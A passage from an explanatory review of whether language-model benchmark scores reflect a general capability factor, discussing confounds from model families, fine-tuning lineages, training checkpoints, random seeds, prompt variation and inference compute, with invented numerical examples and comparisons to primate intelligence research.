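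The remaining dependence matters most for the correlation with size. A fine-tuned model nearly always has the same parameter count as its base model, so thirty versions of one base model provide only one observation of size. Ilić and Gignac resampled individual models and obtained a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.59 for the correlation between the general factor and parameter count. If their models provided only as much information as 60 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 0.33 to 0.70.

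### One line for each family

A table of base models avoids most of these siblings but still contains families. Ruan and colleagues describe each family with a straight line:

capability = slope of family × log compute + intercept of family.

Each family has a slope and an intercept for each capability. The slope measures how much the family gains from more compute, and the intercept measures how capable it is at a given starting point. Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 77 base models from 21 families. The lines explained over 90% of the variance in the first component within each family whose compute the researchers knew.

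That figure is easier to reach than it sounds, since most families have only a few sizes. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, score 10, 20 and 25. The second gain is half the first, yet a straight line fitted against the logarithm of compute still explains 96% of the variance in scores.

If the equation holds exactly, all capabilities that rise with compute are perfectly correlated within a family, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Between families, the correlation depends on how the intercepts and slopes vary. Three invented families show how much these correlations can differ. Each has a small, a medium and a large model, with ten times the compute at each step.

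| Family | Knowledge scores | Coding scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mostly on prose | 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Balanced | 40, 50, 60 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Trained mostly on code | 30, 40, 50 | 50, 60, 70 |

Knowledge and coding have a correlation of 1 within each family, −1 among the three models of any one size, and zero across all nine models. If each step in size were a hundredfold increase in compute, and the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same, the correlation across all nine would rise to 0.6. Such differences between families are realistic, since Ruan and colleagues' sample includes both Llama, a general-purpose family, and StarCoder, which BigCode trained on code.

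An analyst has to compare model families to learn whether a recipe that improves one skill also improves others at equal compute, so the number of cases is the number of families. With 21 independent families, two unrelated skills could show a correlation of up to about ±0.43 by chance. A count of 21 overstates the number of independent cases, because some families share ancestry. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained further on code.

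When slopes differ between families, which recipe is better depends on how much compute both families get. For example, one family might score 40 at average compute and gain 12 points for each tenfold increase, while another scores 48 and gains 8. The second is better at average compute, but the first catches up at 100 times that amount and leads beyond it.

### The base model as a hidden confounder

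Models fine-tuned from the same base model share its pretraining compute, training text and design, so comparing them controls for all three without estimates. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using the same version of the leaderboard as Kearns. They treat the base model as a common confounder because a stronger base model tends to raise scores on every benchmark for the models fine-tuned from it.

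The leaderboard's base-model column often lists another fine-tuned model rather than the original. Jin and colleagues therefore used model names, designs and parameter counts to identify the original base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 entries. Qwen2.5-14B was the base model for 332 of them.

The leaderboard's six benchmarks include IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a limit on the length of its answer. Jin and colleagues compare base models with the average of their instruction-tuned descendants, leaving out those specialised in mathematics. These are some of the scores, in percent:

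| Base model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 53 | 33 → 35 | 5 → 11 | 33 → 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 57 | 41 → 41 | 13 → 17 | 36 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 61 | 44 → 43 | 23 → 33 | 32 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 → 82 | 53 → 49 | 29 → 55 | 40 → 32 |

Across the four base models, scores on IFEval (instruction following) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions) correlate at 0.89, though four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The two scores don't rise together within each lineage. Instruction tuning raised IFEval scores by 28 to 46 points, while MMLU-Pro scores moved by at most four points and rose in only one lineage. GPQA scores fell in all four lineages.

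The table also shows that models from the same lineage are more alike on some benchmarks than on others. Fine-tuning hardly changes MMLU-Pro scores, so models fine-tuned from the same base will score much alike, and a large leaderboard may contain little more information about MMLU-Pro than its list of base models. IFEval scores vary a lot between such models, so the effective sample size for IFEval is larger.

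#### Components within single lineages

Jin and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the whole leaderboard and separately on the descendants of each of eight popular base models. The first component explained 76% of the variance across the leaderboard and between 63% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 91% (Gemma 2 9B) within lineages. The high shares within lineages could reflect a general factor at equal scale, but there are two other possible explanations.

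The first component can explain a large share of the variance because one benchmark varies much more than the rest. Suppose an analyst uses raw percentages, and IFEval scores have a standard deviation of 20 points while five other benchmarks each have one of 5. Even if all six were uncorrelated, the first component would explain 400/525, or 76%, of the variance, and it would consist of IFEval alone. Standardising the scores prevents this. To detect a problem of this kind, an analyst needs the component's weights as well as its share of variance.

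Failed fine-tuning can also produce a general factor. A model damaged by training may give garbled answers and lose points on every test. Suppose the models in a lineage differ only by unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, except that 10% of them score 20 points lower on every test. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 36/37, or about 0.97. The general factor would be real, but it would measure damage rather than differences in ability among working models.

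The components also differ between lineages. For five of the eight base models, the first three components span nearly the same space of score patterns, so the same three dimensions can describe the descendants of all five. The components for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are clearly different. Factors computed across the whole leaderboard therefore blend the components of different lineages and may not describe any one lineage well.

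A prediction test supports this. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of the Qwen2.5-14B descendants and estimated them in two ways, from the other scores in that lineage and from the entire leaderboard. The lineage alone gave a lower average error for 19 of the 20 ways of choosing three benchmarks to leave complete. With IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA complete, the typical error was 7.0 points using the lineage and 12.4 using the leaderboard. A few hundred relatives usually gave better estimates than thousands of mixed models, as one would expect if relationships between lineages are a poor guide to relationships within them.

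#### From correlations to causes

Jin and colleagues propose a causal order among three capabilities, in which general ability influences instruction following and both influence advanced mathematics. They first break the scores in each lineage into statistically independent sources of variation. They then look for one set of capabilities, shared by all lineages, in which each capability depends only on its own source and on the capabilities earlier in the order. The strengths of these links may differ between lineages.

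Jin and colleagues fitted their model to descendants of four base models, two from Llama and two from Qwen2.5. When they added two smaller base models, the second and third capabilities kept their meaning, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. This change makes the first capability weak evidence for a general ability that all models share.

Jin and colleagues also tested the link from instruction following to mathematics by fine-tuning base models on roughly 500 examples from IFEval. Scores on MATH Level 5 rose by 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3 for Qwen2.5 14B, but did not change for Llama 3 8B and fell by 1 point for Gemma 2 9B. The Qwen models improved even though the examples weren't mathematics problems, but the researchers acknowledge that the gains may reflect better formatting of answers rather than better mathematics.

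Holding the base model constant prevents anything learned in pretraining from contributing to the factor. If pretraining creates a general capability and fine-tuning only adjusts how a model uses it, that capability will vary between lineages but hardly at all within them. A weak factor within lineages would therefore not rule out a single capability, and neither would a factor that disappears when compute is held equal.

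### Reconstructing lineages from text

Developers don't always disclose which model they started from. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method from population genetics to infer a model's ancestry from its outputs alone. They gave each model 128 unfinished lines of text, sampled 32 continuations of each line, and compared the first four characters of the continuations across models. In their analogy, each unfinished line corresponds to a gene and each continuation to a variant of that gene.

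The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for each continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all the texts. If one model continues a line with "like" 75% of the time and "love" 25%, and another does the reverse, their similarity on that line is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. Identical models score 1, and models with no continuation in common score 0. The distance between two models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the table of distances into a family tree.

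For five descendants of Mistral 7B with a documented history, the method recovered the true tree from mathematical texts. With computer code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it largely grouped models by family, but it mixed up several families that were trained separately, including OPT and Pythia. Yax and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data contained overlapping web text. The method also separated Llama models by size. The distances therefore reflect descent, training data and probably scale, so using them to correct for shared ancestry might also remove some of the effect of scale.

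Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they left out one family at a time, fitted the prediction to the rest, and tested it on the omitted family. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average. Kearns's prediction test was easier in this respect because it split models by score rather than by family. Models from the same family could fall on both sides of the split, so a model's other scores may have predicted the missing one partly by indicating its family.

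### Species and shared ancestry

Biologists have long faced the same problem when comparing species. Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) illustrates it with 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits may be unrelated within each group and still correlate strongly across all 40 species, because the groups' ancestors happened to differ on both. That correlation reflects only one independent comparison, between the two ancestors.

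Felsenstein's remedy is to analyse differences between related species instead of the species' own values. The analyst first subtracts one sister species' value from the other's on each trait, so that the difference reflects only what has changed since they split. The analyst then divides each difference by the square root of the time available for change, estimates the ancestor's value from its descendants, and compares ancestors in the same way. A tree of n species yields n − 1 such contrasts, which are independent if traits drift at random along the branches.

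Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland applied these ideas to general intelligence in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011). They counted published reports of behaviours such as tool use, innovation, social learning and deception in 62 primate species, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each one. The behaviours correlated across species, and a single factor summarised them. Species that scored higher on this factor tended to have larger brains, and the pattern remained after corrections for shared ancestry.

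A general factor across species could exist without one among individuals of the same species, and vice versa. Ilić and Gignac mention studies that found general factors among individual orangutans, dogs and deer. Brain size plays much the same role in the primate data as scale does among models, and correcting for ancestry doesn't remove its effect. If large brains evolved several times and many abilities improved each time, the factor will remain after the correction, and it will still be unclear whether brain size improved one general ability or many separate ones.

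Contrasts are in one respect easier to compute for models than for primates, whose ancestors are extinct. A base model is usually still available, so an analyst can subtract its scores directly from those of its descendants. The changes from base to instruction-tuned models in Jin and colleagues' table are such contrasts. But models fit the method badly in other respects. A merged model has two or more parents, which a simple tree can't represent. Developers also change models on purpose, often copying what worked for a competitor, so changes in separate lineages aren't independent as random drift would be.

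Reader and colleagues inferred that high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Those separate origins are better evidence of a link between abilities than many closely related species would be. The closest equivalent for models would be if several developers each changed one training recipe while keeping compute fixed, and found that many unrelated skills improved together.

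## Checkpoints, prompt variants and other variation within one model

The rows of a score table can be checkpoints from one training run, repeated runs of one recipe, or one model under different prompts or reasoning budgets, instead of different models. This removes many differences between developers and models, but a general factor across such rows describes a different kind of variation from a factor across released models.

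### Checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints from one run share a design, a parameter count and a source of training text. Only the amount of training varies, and training compute varies with it. Most scores rise as training goes on, so they correlate across checkpoints even if the skills are unrelated, as abilities do among children of mixed ages. These are invented scores for five evenly spaced checkpoints:

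| Checkpoint | Knowledge | Coding | Change in knowledge | Change in coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 38 | 28 | +8 | +8 |
| 3 | 50 | 36 | +12 | +8 |
| 4 | 58 | 48 | +8 | +12 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | +12 | +12 |

Knowledge and coding scores correlate at 0.99 across checkpoints, but their changes from one checkpoint to the next have a correlation of zero. A stretch of training that helped knowledge more than usual was no more likely than any other to help coding more than usual. Both scores rise by an average of 10 points per stretch, but this shared trend doesn't affect the correlation between the changes, because adding a constant to every change leaves the correlation the same.

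In real training runs, gains are large early on and small later. If both tests gained 20, 10, 5 and then 2 points, the changes would correlate perfectly. An analyst with several runs can remove this effect by subtracting the average change across runs at each stage. Changes are also noisier than scores. Suppose the true changes on two tests correlate perfectly and have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score has random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Each change then contains two errors, so its variance is 1 + 2 = 3, and the observed correlation is 1/3. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates this kind of noise from the spread of scores over a run's last few checkpoints, where little of the trend remains.

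Researchers can run such analyses on public model suites. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models built for research on how behaviour changes with training and size. Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints, from before the first training step to the final one, step 143,000. OLMo 2, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public intermediate checkpoints.

Scores can fall during training, and a shared fall makes tests correlate just as a shared rise does. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) followed small Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training. Accuracy fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except the largest. On four of the eight tasks, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande, models of every size did no better than guessing throughout training, so those tasks would contribute almost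 nothing to a factor.

Whether a model's score rises or falls between checkpoints can depend on how researchers test it. In *No Second Run* (2026), a base model's average score fell from 61.4 to 60.8 between two checkpoints, but its average after light fine-tuning rose from 66.2 to 66.8. If such differences in preparation affect many benchmarks at once, the score changes will correlate for reasons that have little to do with ability.

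A general factor computed across the checkpoints of one training run mostly measures how far training has progressed. Unlike a factor computed across released models, it can show whether skills improve together as one model trains, but it cannot show whether a single capability is responsible.

#### Training copies of one checkpoint

Researchers can also run a version of the electric heater experiment with little compute by copying a checkpoint and training each copy on something different. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did this with an OLMo 2 model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each copy briefly on the answers to one benchmark, then tested it on a standard set of benchmarks. Training on ARC Easy raised the score on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points, and training on one benchmark also affected scores on another in several other cases.

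Both ARC tests consist of school science questions, so the copy may have improved by learning shared facts or getting better at the format, rather than by gaining a general capability. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the procedure with ten unrelated experiments, such as adding mathematics problems, invented facts or text with a hidden trigger, they found no sign that any experiment affected the outcome of another.

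They also ran all ten experiments in one full training run. The resulting model was clearly better than the original at the kind of mathematics problem they had added, but its accuracy on 10,000 questions from ordinary benchmarks was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the original. Training can evidently improve one skill in a small model without improving the rest. But the mathematics problems made up only 0.09% of the training data, and a larger share might have had wider effects.

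### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that determines a model's initial parameter values and the order in which it sees the training text. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same compute, design and data, so they are the closest equivalent among models to children of the same age. If a general factor appears among them, neither scale nor a developer's choices can be the cause.

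Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five model sizes and combined them with the original Pythia runs, for ten seeds per size. They don't report correlations between tasks, and it seems no other analysis of these runs does either. But the mean correlation at each size can be inferred from one of their published figures.

For the four tasks on which the models beat guessing, they standardised the final scores across seeds, averaged them for each run, and reported the variance of those averages. The average of four standardised scores with a mean correlation of r has a variance of (1 + 3r)/4, so solving for r gives the right-hand column.

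| Parameters (millions) | Variance of the average | Implied mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 comes mainly from two failed runs, in which training loss spiked and scores were poor afterwards. As with damaged fine-tuned models, a failure that lowers every score produces a very strong factor. The other four sizes average 0.59. With ten runs and four unrelated tests, chance alone would rarely push the mean correlation above 0.3, so some runs do seem to turn out better than others on all four tasks.

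This is the most direct evidence available for a general factor that neither compute nor data can explain, but the factor may reflect only how much each run deteriorated late in training. The smallest models lost accuracy in that period, and if some runs had lost more than others by the final checkpoint, they would score lower on every test. A temporary dip at the last checkpoint would have the same effect. An analyst could reduce the influence of such dips by averaging each run's last few checkpoints before computing correlations, as *Signal and Noise* does when it measures differences between seeds.

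A small comparison using a larger model shows no general factor. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters at 90% of its training and completed the training three times, each time on different text. Scores on ten individual tasks had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points across the three runs. The ten-task average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 if the scores varied independently and 0.45 if they were perfectly correlated. The actual figure was 0.1. This is weak evidence, however, because there were only three runs and they shared 90% of their training.

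Standardised scores also hide how small the differences between seeds are. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. Scores on single benchmarks can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy differed greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the training text in the same order, although HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

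Runs with similar total scores can also give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers question by question using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was only about 0.5.

These runs also vary less than children of one age, who differ in their genes, homes and teachers. So a weak factor among the runs would not rule out a single capability, as with models from one lineage. Runs with equal compute but different training data, such as DataDecide's models, better match the variety among children, although a developer's choice of text can then also influence the factor.

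### Prompts as test-takers

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. When an analyst varies only the prompt, the model's parameters stay fixed, so all the variation comes from how the model responds to different wording, formats or roles. Several personality studies have treated each prompt or each repeated answer as a separate person.

Factor analysis needs variation, but a model may give nearly the same answers every time. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) created variation with personas, which are short descriptions of a character for the model to play. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, then tested whether personas reproduce the factors found in people. They collected 100 completed questionnaires in each setting from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each questionnaire had 60 items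 designed to measure five traits.

None of the models showed the clear five-factor pattern found in human samples. In a separate test, the models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. This tendency can create its own factor because it pushes the answers to all items in the same direction.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models by varying the randomness of the answers instead of using personas, and compared them with responses from 365 people. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, so it seems to reflect wording rather than personality.

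The problem appears in the correlations between traits and would not have been visible in average scores. Among people, honesty and humility correlated at −0.57 with a psychopathy scale and at −0.33 with a sadistic cruelty scale. For GPT-3.5, the correlations with all four dark traits were positive and nearly identical, at 0.40 or 0.41. One general response habit would explain this pattern more easily than four separate traits would.

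Later studies have had mixed results:

- *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) generated answers to a questionnaire about study habits that should have five factors. Parallel analysis suggested four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMA.
- *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) looked for six human traits among simulated characters. A six-factor solution recovered only two of them.
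- *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) came much closer. On items held out from training, its factor loadings had a similarity of 0.85 to human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method feeds the correlations between human traits into the model, so it can't show that such a structure arises without them.

Some datasets treat repeated runs of the same model as separate rows. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 375 rows, with 15 runs from each of 25 models. If each model answers consistently, these rows contain little more information than 25 independent cases, far fewer than the 240 questionnaire items. The factors also mix differences between models with variation between runs of the same model, and the two need not have the same structure.

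#### The effect of wording on ability scores

Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so these failures bear only indirectly on tests of ability. But prompts also affect ability scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed the models' rankings.

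Part of the variation between prompts comes from rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Scores varied much less and model rankings were more consistent when another language model judged whether each answer was correct than when a program looked for an exact match.

Scoring failures can produce a perfect general factor. Suppose a model would score 80% on a knowledge test and 60% on a coding test, but some prompts lead it to write answers that the scoring program can't parse. If a prompt makes the same share f of answers unparseable on each test, the scores are 80(1 − f) and 60(1 − f). As f varies across prompts, the two scores correlate at 1, although the model's abilities don't change.

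#### Individuals, occasions or error

Peereboom and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a language model corresponds to one person or a population. For ability tests, the answer depends on what the prompt changes. If two prompts are different wordings of the same question, the difference in scores is measurement error. When measuring a model's mathematical ability, for example, it is therefore sensible to average its scores over several wordings.

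Changing the prompt to allow worked steps or supply examples is more like testing the same child on a different day. A child may do better on every test after a good night's sleep, so a factor computed across days would reflect alertness rather than intelligence. Similarly, a factor computed across such prompts reflects how well each prompt brings out abilities the model already has.

Personas have a better claim to be individuals, but only if each one keeps the same profile when researchers test it again and that profile predicts its behaviour on other tasks. Even then, an ability factor across personas would be hard to interpret. A model told to play a confused beginner may give wrong answers to questions it could get right, so the factor could simply measure how competent a character each prompt describes.

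Factors found across one model's prompts may also not hold across different models. In psychology, a test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for comparing measurements between humans and language models. The same condition applies when comparing one model's prompts with a set of different models, because a benchmark that is very sensitive to format could have a high loading across prompts and a low one across models.

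### Tokens as a second form of scale

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Models can use more of it by writing out longer reasoning, running programs or trying again after a mistake. Researchers measure it in tokens. In an earlier study of cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget raised it by about the same amount. Scores can therefore rise with inference compute much as they do with training compute, although the model's parameters don't change.

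In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger inference budgets than usual. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where published budgets vary.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
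| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench also gained almost nothing, even with a budget more than 600 times as large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary, suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in coding and mathematics. Inference compute thus raises some scores far more than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it raises one capability on which all tests depend equally.

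McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and, on most benchmarks, gave credit if any answer was correct. Under that rule, a model's score can't fall as its budget grows, so any two benchmarks on which the model improves will correlate positively across budgets, whatever skills they test. If an analyst treated one model at several budgets as the rows of a table, these results would therefore guarantee a positive manifold.

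Inference compute can also distort factors across different models, because newer models gain more from additional tokens. AISI measured the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80% success. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the estimated trend in frontier performance was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

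Larger shared differences between models make a general factor stronger. Suppose that at a small budget, shared and separate differences each contribute a variance of 1 to every score, so tests correlate at 0.5. If the same models answer the same questions with a larger budget, and this widens the shared differences by half, the shared variance rises to 2.25 and the correlation rises to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

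Inference budgets also differ between rows in existing tables. Zhu's factor may partly reflect inference compute, since some models appear at several reasoning settings. In Epoch AI's component analysis, one model's best result may have used many more tokens than another's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, across a wide range of budgets, which would also let an analyst see how the factor changes as the budget grows.

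### Generality without a population

All the factors so far describe differences between rows, so they don't measure how general any one system is. A population with a strong general factor may still contain a few narrow specialists. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of generality for a single system. By this measure, a system is general if it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

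The measure starts with a curve showing the share of tasks that the system solves at each difficulty h, written ψ(h). Capability is the area under this curve. A second quantity, M, is the area under h × ψ(h), which is larger when the successes lie among harder tasks. Then

spread = √(2M − capability²) and generality = 1/spread.

Take three invented systems and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

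| What the system solves | Capability | M | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 |

If the tasks are spread evenly over the difficulty range, all three systems score 50%. The system that solves every task in the easier half has a spread of zero, so its generality is unlimited. A system that solves half the tasks at every difficulty level has a generality of 0.2, and it may be good at some subjects and bad at others.

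Generality in this sense can exist without a general factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Yet some people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to their own difficulty limit. The measure also doesn't depend on which other systems are in the sample, whereas adding many copies of one specialised program could change the result of a factor analysis.

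The weakness is that the result depends on how difficulty is measured. In another test, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. The correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and +0.11 with another. If analysts instead call a task difficult because few other systems solve it, the result again depends on which systems are in the population.

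Human working time is one possible scale that doesn't depend on which AI models are in the sample. AISI found that tasks that take skilled people longer also require more tokens from AI agents, although the results varied a lot and cover only cybersecurity and software engineering. In other cases, time is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, a long multiplication takes a person minutes but takes a computer almost no time.

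The result also applies only to the tasks in the test. A chess program that solves every chess problem up to some level would count as perfectly general if the test contained only chess problems. High generality does not show that a system has a single capability, either. A developer who trained a hundred separate skills to the same level would produce a very general system, as in the contingent world.

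### Matching the population to the question

Someone choosing between products wants a comparison to include differences due to scale, because they want the better model, whatever made it better. Forecasters also need these differences, to predict what happens as scale grows. For someone trying to explain why abilities correlate, the same differences are a confound.

| Question | Most suitable population | What to watch for |
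|---|---|---|
| Which product is better overall? | Released models, one row each, at equal token budgets | The benchmarks may not resemble the buyer's work |
| How capable will larger models be? | Models across a wide range of scale, preferably in several families | A trend may change when developers change their methods |
| Why do abilities correlate? | Runs with equal compute but different data or seeds, and copies of one checkpoint with different further training | Failed runs and familiarity with test formats can imitate a general ability |
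| How general is this system? | One system, on varied tasks with an independent scale of difficulty | The answer depends on the tasks, the difficulty scale and the token budget |
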